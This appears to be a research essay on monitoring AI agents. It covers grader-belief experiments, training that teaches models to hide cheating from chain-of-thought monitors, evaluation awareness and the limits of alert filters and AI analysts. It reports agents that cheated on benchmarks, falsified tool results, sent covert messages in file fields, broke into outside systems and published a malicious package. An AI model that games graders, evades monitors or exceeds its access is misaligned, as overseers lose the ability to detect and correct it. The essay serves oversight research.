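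In the articles for one copy, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's articles reverse both preferences. The researchers then measure how often each copy uses the style, and subtract:

grader gap = rate(grader wants it, developer does not) − rate(developer wants it, grader does not)

If one copy uses the style in 80 per cent of its answers and the other in 30 per cent (invented figures), the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would score about zero. A model might adopt a style just from reading about it often, and subtracting one copy's rate from the other's largely removes that effect.

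The researchers applied the method to several stages of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the gap stayed small.

They also planted beliefs about honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. Whether the model from late in training kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finished tasks. The early model's behaviour depended much less on this belief.

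To check the method, the researchers measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned cheating less thoroughly.

The experiment used early versions of a model that OpenAI later trained further, and repeated training on false articles probably instills a belief more firmly than one published paper would. But the experiment does establish that the belief caused the change, while the ExploitGym transcripts are only suggestive evidence of this.

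### Training on the monitor's verdict

Training can teach an agent to evade its monitor even if the agent never reads or understands anything about the monitor. Suppose an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and admits it in its reasoning in 80 of those 100. A monitor reads the reasoning, and the developer lowers the reward for each run it flags. The 20 runs in which the agent cheats without admitting it still earn full reward, so training makes silent cheating more likely.

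After some time, the model might cheat in 60 runs, down from 100, and admit it in only three. The number of flags would have fallen by 96 per cent, from 80 to three, while cheating fell by only 40 per cent. The monitor's recall would have dropped from 80 per cent to 5, but a developer who looked only at the flags would think the problem was nearly solved.

Those figures are invented, but Baker and colleagues observed this kind of outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They used one language model to monitor another that was being trained on coding tasks. The monitor caught considerably more cheating when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the monitored model learned to keep its intent out of its chain of thought while it continued to cheat.

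OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026. In them, it advises developers to keep chains of thought away from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company also wants developers to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Developers can follow both recommendations if the grader scores only what the model did.

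Companies have found it hard to keep models' reasoning hidden from graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

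OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own past training runs. A grader that could see the model's reasoning had scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably slight, because seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the grader's scores and the reasoning remained about as useful to monitors as before.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that an effect too small to measure might still matter in a very long training run. The reviewer imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and a grader that marks down only those. That is 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent, or 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip). If the whole run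 used ten trillion tokens, which is the review's rough guess, this would be 150 million tokens of training against mentioning such goals. The model might stop mentioning them, and a general monitorability score would hardly change.

The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training suppressed concerning statements of this sort. OpenAI staff told him they considered his scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Outsiders cannot judge this much better than he can, because they don't know how long the training lasted.

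The same review notes that rewarding a model's outputs can change its chain of thought even if graders never see it. New models also sometimes learn from the outputs of older ones, so they could inherit a habit of leaving things out.

Models are bad at controlling their reasoning on request, which is somewhat reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers gave models instructions such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the chain of thought. Success rates ran from 0.1 to 36.1 per cent across more than 13 models, and most stayed below 10 per cent. Telling a model about the monitoring raised its rate by four percentage points at most. However, training could teach a model to leave something out without being instructed to, and a low score on this test can't rule that out.

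### Silent monitoring

Lu proposes "silent monitoring" to block the return paths from the monitor to the agent during a test. The monitor receives actions, tool calls and network activity through a one-way connection. It never questions the agent, changes its inputs or rewards, or writes anything where the agent could read it. It sends findings only to the human evaluators and to storage that neither the agent under test nor any agent helping with the evaluation can alter. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend one part of this design, storing transcripts where nobody can change them after they are written.

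Lu lists the drawbacks as extra computation, storage and review effort. Storage is probably the smallest of these for transcripts. At about four bytes per token, a 5-million-token transcript takes up 20 megabytes, and 1,300 of them would fit on an ordinary phone. Complete network traffic would need far more space.

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is a lot of money for a large developer, but the expense seems justified in tests where evaluators have switched safeguards off.

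Review may be the largest cost when something goes wrong. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of AI model access in six days of studying the Hugging Face attack, or roughly $300 per transcript, even though AI agents did most of the reading. An evaluator could not spend that much on every run, but she could record every run in full and save the expensive review for selected ones.

The hardest drawback to accept is that the monitor's findings do not correct the agent. This matters little in a test, because the evaluator wants to learn what the agent does. In training, a developer who sees a model learning to cheat must keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward, but can still fix the tasks that encourage cheating. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets may be impossible to exploit with the intended flaw, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for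 cheats. Removing such tasks would reduce the incentive to cheat without teaching the model anything about the monitor.

Findings can also reach models more slowly, between runs. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that developers turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests, then improve their models on those tests. Over several generations, this could favour models that misbehave only where nobody catches them. Lu's one-way connection protects a single run, but it doesn't affect the decisions people make between runs. It would be sensible to keep one monitor's findings out of all such decisions and use them only to check the other monitors, much as researchers set aside test data that they never train on.

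A supervisor who intervenes also gives the agents evidence that they are being watched. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13, some of those still running noticed that their credentials had stopped working, and one told the board. Stopping a single agent may likewise alert the rest if they can communicate, so it would be better to stop all the connected runs together. Lu rightly insists on stopping activity that could affect real systems, whatever the agents learn from it.

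### What a clean record proves about a model that recognises tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. An agent may recognise a test with no information about its monitor, perhaps because the task looks artificial. Silent monitoring can't prevent that, and Lu accepts that an agent may also recognise the monitoring.

The clearest figures come from the training of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The rate on alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, although this stage included no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on tests of ordinary ability.

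They also tracked metagaming, their term for a broader habit of reasoning about graders or oversight that are not part of the task as described. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, which also appeared in a test where reasoning length hardly changed. A model can metagame and still be wrong about the oversight, as the agents in ExploitGym were.

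Later training had mixed effects. In a test where models can falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the end of that stage and the released model, and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misbehaviour from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

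Written remarks give only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test, since a model can recognise one without saying so. Developers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

How much does this weaken a clean record? Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly disposed, and that such a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of tests if it took them for real. Suppose also that it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that a sound model never misbehaves. The model then passes 100 tests without a single bad action:

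| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that a bad model passes all 100 | Chance that the model is bad, given that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If the model recognises a random fifth of the tests, the clean record is still strong evidence. Even if it recognises half, the evaluator can lower her estimate from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent. The record becomes nearly useless only when the model recognises almost every test.

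But recognition can vary with the kind of test. o3 showed it in alignment tests and not in ability tests, so an average over both would make the alignment results look more trustworthy than they are. If a model recognises every honesty test and no coding test, the bottom row applies to its honesty, even if it recognises few tests overall. Evaluators should therefore estimate recognition separately for each kind of test. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track recognition and set levels at which they will block progress, though The Indian Express does not report the levels.

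OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports on special training to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement might come from models getting better at recognising tests. The training may well have helped, but the thirtyfold drop may overstate how much.

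A record that contains misbehaviour is more reliable evidence than a clean one, because recognising a test does not always make a model behave. OpenAI's agents knew that they were working on a benchmark and still attacked Hugging Face. Recognising a test can even make behaviour worse. Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after persuading itself that the internet around it was simulated, and it might have held back had it believed the internet was real. So although the incident did happen, it is a poor guide to how often the model would do such a thing in ordinary use.

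## What do alert thresholds, searches and AI-written summaries remove?

A large developer stores far more transcripts than its staff could read, so supervisors see most of the record through filters. They usually don't see what the filters leave out, which can include plain evidence of misbehaviour.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, and 100 of them contain something serious. Its monitor flags 90 per cent of the serious ones and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. This produces 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If the team has time to read 500 alerts and picks them at random, it can expect to find

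500 × 90 / 10,089 ≈ 4.5

serious transcripts. The monitor is still very useful. Without it, 500 transcripts picked at random from the whole million would contain 0.05 serious ones on average, so the monitor has made the team's reading about 90 times as productive. But a manager who hears that the monitor has 90 per cent recall would probably not guess that the team sees four or five of the hundred serious cases.

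Raising the alert threshold removes false alarms and true ones together. The next table uses invented figures for how fast each falls, and again the team can read 500 alerts:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Serious transcripts the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97% | 5% | 97 | 49,995 | 1 |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 4 or 5 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | 1,000 | 33 |
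| High | 55% | 0.045% | 55 | 450 | 54 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 40 |

The monitor with the best recall gives the worst result. The team finds the most when the number of alerts roughly matches the number it can read. At lower thresholds, false alarms use up the team's time. At the highest threshold, the team reads every alert and could have read 360 more.

The team could get much the same result by keeping a low threshold and reading the highest-scoring alerts first, which would leave the others in a queue where someone could return to them. Either way, the team depends on the monitor to give serious events high scores. In the fourth row, 45 serious transcripts fall below the threshold, probably including kinds of event that the monitor's designers had never seen.

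### What overload does to reviewers

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every true alert they open, but they may miss some after seeing many false ones. Hospitals have long had a similar problem, called alarm fatigue, in which staff who hear alarms all day, most of them needless, start to respond slowly or not at all.

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, expect the same from people who must approve AI agents' actions. A workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five requests that all look equally important, and a tired reviewer clicks "Approve All". An attacker could also time a dangerous request for a busy period. The worry is plausible, but it comes from a catalogue of threats that the researchers drafted with generative AI and had an expert check. They did not measure how often reviewers behave this way.

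Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides some evidence from practice. Automated monitors looked for training environments, the tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning, that a model could cheat in. A person then decided whether each flag was correct. By spring 2026 the company was building environments faster than it could vet them. It found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Like the OpenAI staff who let the run of June 27 continue, these reviewers had received a correct alert.

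Anthropic doesn't attribute this to fatigue, and a low base rate of flawed environments probably doesn't explain it either. When the company froze its environments in April and checked them, it flagged over 10 per cent for problems and reinstated those only after they had been fixed. If a tenth of environments are flawed, about nine in ten flags from a monitor with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would be correct, so reviewers would have little reason to distrust it. Either the real monitor was much less precise, or reviewers had other reasons to approve flagged environments, such as a shortage of time. Anthropic is addressing both possibilities by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise.

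Wrongly dismissing an alert has the same effect as missing it. If reviewers dismiss 30 per cent of the true alerts they read, the team in the fourth row finds 38 serious transcripts instead of 54. If that share rises as false alarms become more common, the low thresholds do even worse than the table shows.

### Recall on known cases

Developers usually estimate a monitor's recall by running it on cases they have already found. Anthropic did this with the break-ins its models had committed during evaluations. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth, and the classifiers that block dangerous autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two of them.

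Another set of monitors reads stored transcripts, including the chain of thought, for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident that Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model's chain of thought included an argument that the internet around it was simulated, and the monitor accepted that argument.

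Even a perfect score on three incidents is weak evidence, because the 95 per cent Wilson interval for the detection rate is about 44 to 100 per cent. Testing on more incidents would narrow the interval, but would not fix the more basic problem that known cases are not a random sample of all cases. They are known because a monitor, search or victim noticed them, and a new monitor that works in a similar way will tend to notice them too. Developers also tune monitors on known cases, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

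Let u be the share of serious events that belong to kinds nobody has yet identified. Then

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on known kinds + u × recall on unknown kinds

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of serious events of known kinds and 10 per cent of those of unknown kinds. If a tenth of serious events are of unknown kinds, its overall recall is 82 per cent. If half are, it is 50 per cent. The developer's test gives 90 per cent in both cases, because it measures only recall on known kinds, not recall on unknown kinds or the share of events that are unknown.

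The unknown share is sometimes large. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on its training tasks until late in training. Before May 2026, few developers would have thought to test a monitor on agents leaving each other notes in a package server.

### Searches find what the searcher expects

A search can also miss relevant records, even though it has no score threshold to adjust. The person who writes the query rarely knows its recall, which is the share of relevant records it finds.

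A keyword search missed clear refusals in an example from *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to know why a model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and they saw in some low-scoring transcripts that the agent had sometimes declined to go on. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, and found a few refusals. When they read further, they found clear refusals that contained none of these words, and the phrasing varied between generations of models. They replaced the search with a language model that read each transcript whole and sorted it into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

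Refusals are easy to find with a search because they are generally worded to make the refusal clear to the user. Agents that are cheating, however, may develop a private vocabulary. On the message board, agents used "poisoned" for an agent that had seen the secret string and "oracle" for a source of information about the grader. A search for "cheating" would miss a message written entirely in those terms.

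Anthropic's July review, which found the three incidents, used AI agents to search for evaluation runs that might have had internet access. The agents missed a whole set of runs. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. That was about three months before what had seemed to be the earliest breach, and the transcript had been in storage for about seven months.

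The company then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This is much better evidence than the July review, mainly because Anthropic chose a broad range of transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training runs and subagent logs. But the first stage can pass on only activity that appears in the text. If an agent ran somebody else's script, and the script made connections without printing an address, the transcript might contain nothing for the search to find. The search did find all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but with only four cases the Wilson interval for its recall starts at about 51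 per cent.

### What METR missed in its first transcripts

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked with the results of two different searches and saw how much depends on the choice of search.

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for indicators of known intrusion steps. According to METR, these indicators included mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, the vulnerabilities that agents had used and the hijacked application on Modal. The later set came from a much simpler search for ExploitGym runs whose text included the message board's location and the prefix that agents put on their messages. This search returned 1,196 transcripts, and tracing the messages showed that they covered far more of the activity.

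The board's location was also one of the indicators for the first set. If matching it alone had been enough, the first set should have been at least as large as the second, so OpenAI must have required more than that match or searched fewer runs. METR doesn't explain the difference.

The simpler search had the advantage of requiring no theory of how the attack worked. It included every agent that touched the board, whether the agent attacked anyone, built tools for others or only asked a question. A search for intrusion steps finds intruders but can easily miss the agents that made the intrusion possible.

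The investigators made several findings only with the broader set. After their second visit to OpenAI, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had kept seeing the term "PHASEONE" and took it for a phase of some collective project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of two agents. One had started the board, and the other had organised much of the cheating research and, while active, had sent roughly 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board. The investigators could also follow, for the first time, how the large projects developed from day to day.

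The falsified tool results also came to light on that visit. An earlier sweep, in which a language model read transcripts for signs of deception, had missed them. METR's follow-up work found a few examples, and a new sweep for tampering then led to the 96 cases. The transcripts and the question had both changed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. But the question probably mattered a lot, because the second visit's sweep had asked about deceiving humans, while the agents were trying to fool an automated grader.

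METR also ran one search for agents that communicated outside the main board and another for agents that tried to delete messages. The deletion search happened to find a method of communication that the communication search had missed, in which agents wrote messages into the descriptive fields of stored files. Investigators can make such lucky finds more likely by running searches with different aims, since one will sometimes find what another misses. If many hits appear in only one of the two searches, that is a sign that both are missing things.

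### Analysts that sympathise with the suspect

The investigators could not read 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they gave the work to AI analysts based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large teams of other AI agents. The investigators then read the results along with selected passages.

These analysts made some serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not realise this for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up. Together they produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to understand, and the most important findings were often not prominent.

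An agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, and labelled the change as harmless network diagnostics. The analyst's write-up never made clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the write-up substantially misleading. When the investigators asked a second analyst to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern because the agent had obtained approval from the board, but that approval had come from other agents taking part in the attack.

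METR found no sign that either analyst was lying. It attributes the error to GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the point of view of whatever agent it is reading about, so a second opinion from the same model slightly compounded the error. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an uncomfortable choice of analyst, because agents running on it had joined the attack and METR could not rule out deliberate deception. Dubois and colleagues mention a milder form of the problem, in which models sometimes grade their own outputs, or those of similar models, too favourably.

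Anthropic's offline monitor went wrong in much the same way when it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

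One of its later experiments suggests a partial remedy. Researchers showed the tool results from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without the preceding reasoning, to fresh copies of the same model. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. A monitor given only the evidence may therefore be less likely to be misled by a bad argument than one that also reads the reasoning. Baker and colleagues found the reverse, because the reasoning in their experiments tended to reveal the cheating, while in the Mythos 5 run it contained excuses for the model's actions. A developer can't know in advance whether the reasoning will reveal a problem or excuse it, so it makes sense to run both kinds of monitor and look closely at any run on which they disagree.

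METR argues that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI analysts. Rough arithmetic supports this. If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, the whole set came to 3.9 billion. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 195,000 hours, or almost a century of full-time work. By the end, OpenAI was letting the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a model could in principle have read everything once in about ten minutes.

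METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but the work would have taken about a century. For an investigation this size, the practical alternative was to leave nearly all of the transcripts unread, which would have hidden much more than the analysts did.

Human attention was still the limit. METR ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. For at least three of them, including the final sweep for attempts to evade security checks, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis. An AI analyst may therefore have correctly described an important finding that no person has read.

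There are ways to make such analysts more reliable. METR got somewhat better results by changing its instructions. Dubois and colleagues recommend testing the whole arrangement again whenever the underlying model changes. They also recommend making the model cite the lines that support each claim, because models sometimes report content that is not in the transcript. A reader can check these citations in seconds, which helps catch invented findings, but they help much less with omissions because the analyst gives no citations for what it leaves out.

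Summaries written by people also leave things out. Redwood Research's short version of the METR report is accurate about the main events but does not mention that most of the analysis was done by AI agents that were often unreliable. Someone who read only that version would probably be too confident in the findings.

### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more orderly use of AI-written summaries. Anthropic had launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, and its safeguards team wanted to catch misuse in which each step looks innocent on its own. For instance, a request to click a button might come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which fakes visits to advertisements.

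A conventional classifier keeps only a score for each interaction, so it can hardly tell these two apart. The team's system works in two stages. A model first condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for one user. The report rates the potential harm and cites typical interactions, which a human reviewer can open.

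The system could also catch harms that nobody had listed, because the model was instructed to flag anything plainly harmful as well as the harms described in its instructions. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might well have missed them.

To test the first stage, staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Those are good results for a model from 2024, but they include summaries with minor defects, since a rating of "Mostly" was sufficient. They are also averages over a varied sample of interactions, most of which may be harmless. If 1 interaction in 100 were harmful, a summariser could omit the crucial detail from every harmful one and still score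 98 per cent on completeness.

The team found the reports on overall patterns harder to grade because they contain more inference. Reviewers read a report and, if they agreed that it pointed to misuse, opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports highly reliable.

That procedure is a good check on false alarms but a poor one on misses, because the random sample came only from users whose reports already looked suspicious. If the first stage dropped a user's misuse, the report would look clean and nobody would open the originals. Sumers and colleagues give volume and user privacy as reasons for not reading unflagged traffic. Volume is a problem everywhere, but privacy is much less of one when the transcripts come from a developer's own agents in a sandbox, so evaluators there have less excuse for leaving unflagged transcripts unread.

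Condensed displays can mislead in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues describe an approval screen on which "Schedule follow-up emails" stands for five tool calls, one of them a query over 50,000 customer records. The description is true, but someone who approves it may not know about the query.

### The data-processing inequality

Could a better model, applied later, repair a bad summary? If the summary is all it has, there is a mathematical limit on what it can do. Let X be what happened, Y the full record and Z what a filter passes on. If the filter worked only from the record, then

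I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that processing a record cannot add information about the events behind it, and that no later step can restore information that an earlier step removed.

Suppose that a run is equally likely to contain any of four things: ordinary work, a failed installation, messages to other agents, or an attack on an outside company. Someone who reads the full record learns which of the four occurred, and that is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now a filter reduces each record to one of two labels, "attack" or "routine", where "routine" covers the other three. With probability 3/4 the reader sees "routine" and still has three equally likely possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. The labels therefore convey

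2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits

on average. A more capable model that receives only the labels has the same 0.81 bits to work with, and it cannot tell the run with messages from the run with the failed installation.

A reader who only wants to know whether an attack took place, though, can learn that from the labels alone. Filters cause problems when somebody later asks a different question. In May 2026, a supervisor at OpenAI might have been content with a label that put notes between agents under "routine", but by July she needed to know about those notes.

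Bits also don't measure importance. A filter that gave ordinary work and attacks one label and the other two events another would convey a full bit, more than 0.81, but would be useless as an alarm.

The inequality applies only when all the information comes from the same record. A firewall log or a message on another server is a separate source of information about X, so it can restore what the transcript or its summary has lost. The inequality also describes what a reader with unlimited time and perfect judgement could extract. Real readers have neither, so a filter can help them even though it only removes information. The team with 500 readings found 0.05 serious transcripts without a monitor and 4.5 with one. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged the evidence better when they had less text to read.

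### Raw records and random samples

A filter does lasting harm only if the original records are lost. Anthropic could find its fourth incident because it had kept the transcripts from January, and METR could ask in August about tampering because OpenAI had kept the tool calls from July.

People often discard records for tidiness. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove empty and incomplete runs before the analysis, leaving 1,247 transcripts. This is reasonable for a study of how often models refuse a task, but it would have been a mistake in the Hugging Face investigation, where the seven runs that broke off together were themselves evidence. Dubois and colleagues do say that the decision should depend on the purpose of the analysis. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) likewise advises analysts to confirm first that the logs contain everything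 their question requires, and names missing context as the most common obstacle. Analysts can follow both recommendations more easily if the discarded runs still exist.

Keeping the originals doesn't help unless someone occasionally checks what the filters rejected. METR did this when it sampled the 18.8 million entries that lacked the agents' usual message prefix and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

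Reading transcripts at random is a good way to find common behaviour. Suppose that 50,000 agents worked on ExploitGym in July and about 1,200 of them used the message board. A reviewer who read 100 transcripts at random would have had a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least one from those 1,200. She would not have needed a theory about what the agents might be doing. The board would have been hard to miss, since agents that found it often wrote about it with great excitement ("We've found other agents!"). At the roughly $300 per transcript that METR spent, the review would have cost about $30,000.

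Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts is nearly useless for finding rare events. In the example with a million transcripts, the monitor at the low threshold misses ten serious ones, which are among the 989,911 it did not flag. A reviewer who reads 500 of those at random has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. She would have to read about 66,000 for an even chance.

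Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling unflagged records to measure misses, and they suggest starting with a broad scanner for rare behaviour. Someone looking for agents that cheat by searching the web, for example, can first flag every use of the internet and then read those transcripts by hand. This concentrates the rare cases enough to make reading worthwhile, provided the broad category contains them. The internet flag would miss an agent that got its answer from a message on an internal package server, because that agent would not have used the internet.

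## How much of the record reaches people outside the company?

People outside a company see even less of a monitoring record than its own staff. The company chooses which records to hand over, and it usually has a say in which questions an investigator may answer and which details she may publish.

### From OpenAI's systems to the public report

The three investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, although OpenAI had planned for two days. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. They received a much broader set of transcripts on August 15, eleven days before publication.

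The investigators had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but not test whether the same model would behave differently with other instructions or with tasks it could solve.

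The evidence shrank at each step:

| Stage | What it contained | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems | Runs by tens of thousands of agents, and about 20 million entries in the board's storage area | – |
| Investigators' data | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million board entries | OpenAI, partly in response to requests |
| Private report to OpenAI | More than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning | The investigators, with AI analysts |
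| Public report | 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, with others paraphrased | The investigators, within OpenAI's limit |

The investigators and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were their key actions, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
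- Did they take steps to conceal what they did?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The question is fair, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, because blaming the benchmark's impossible tasks would take some of the blame off the model's training.

The investigators' agreed period was June 26 to July 13, longer than the week Fortune reported, but nearly everything they read dated from July 7 or later. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They were also not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

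OpenAI covered some of these subjects in its own report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

METR had published its standard for such work the day before the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation needs: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. Ideally, investigators would also remove parts of the training data in experiments to see what changes. METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI it got only interviews and nearly complete transcripts for one message board.

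### Redactions and the reasons for them

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the raw excerpts and withheld some figures about the transcripts, some context on how it had trained and used the research model, and METR's reasons for halving its estimate of the activity lost to resets.

A paraphrase keeps the gist of an agent's reasoning, but a reader can't check whether the investigators understood that reasoning. The investigators marked the passages where they weren't sure.

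Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. OpenAI gave intellectual property as its reason for limiting the excerpts, and a competitor could presumably learn from a model's raw reasoning or even train on it. A detailed account of a flaw in monitoring could help attackers. Disclosure can also affect other companies, and METR left out the names of outside services that nobody had publicly linked to the incident.

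Inviting investigators also carries a legal risk, because it creates documents that a company's opponents may later demand in court. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems. A company can avoid creating such documents by refusing investigators. OpenAI, which California is now suing, has reason to take this risk seriously.

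A trade secret can also be evidence of risk. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, this overlap has led to disputes between evaluators and laboratories. METR's unexplained adjustment for resets is a small example, since the withheld reasons are relevant to how complete the evidence is.

Sometimes a less specific description would protect the secret and still inform the reader. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a review of Anthropic's risk report by one of the company's Claude models. The review criticized Anthropic for removing an entire incident, one of the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. A Claude model is not an independent judge of Anthropic,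 but it had no obvious reason to invent this complaint.

### What the redaction statement covers

METR's report begins with a redaction summary statement, in which METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR explains that the statement shows whether OpenAI removed anything important that it and METR could not agree how to describe. People who have seen both versions are therefore vouching for the public one, which is much better than unexplained cuts.

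The assurance still allows for important redactions that the report mentions, such as the missing context about the research model's training. It also covers only conclusions that answer the seven questions, so a very important fact about whether OpenAI's safeguards worked could fall outside it.

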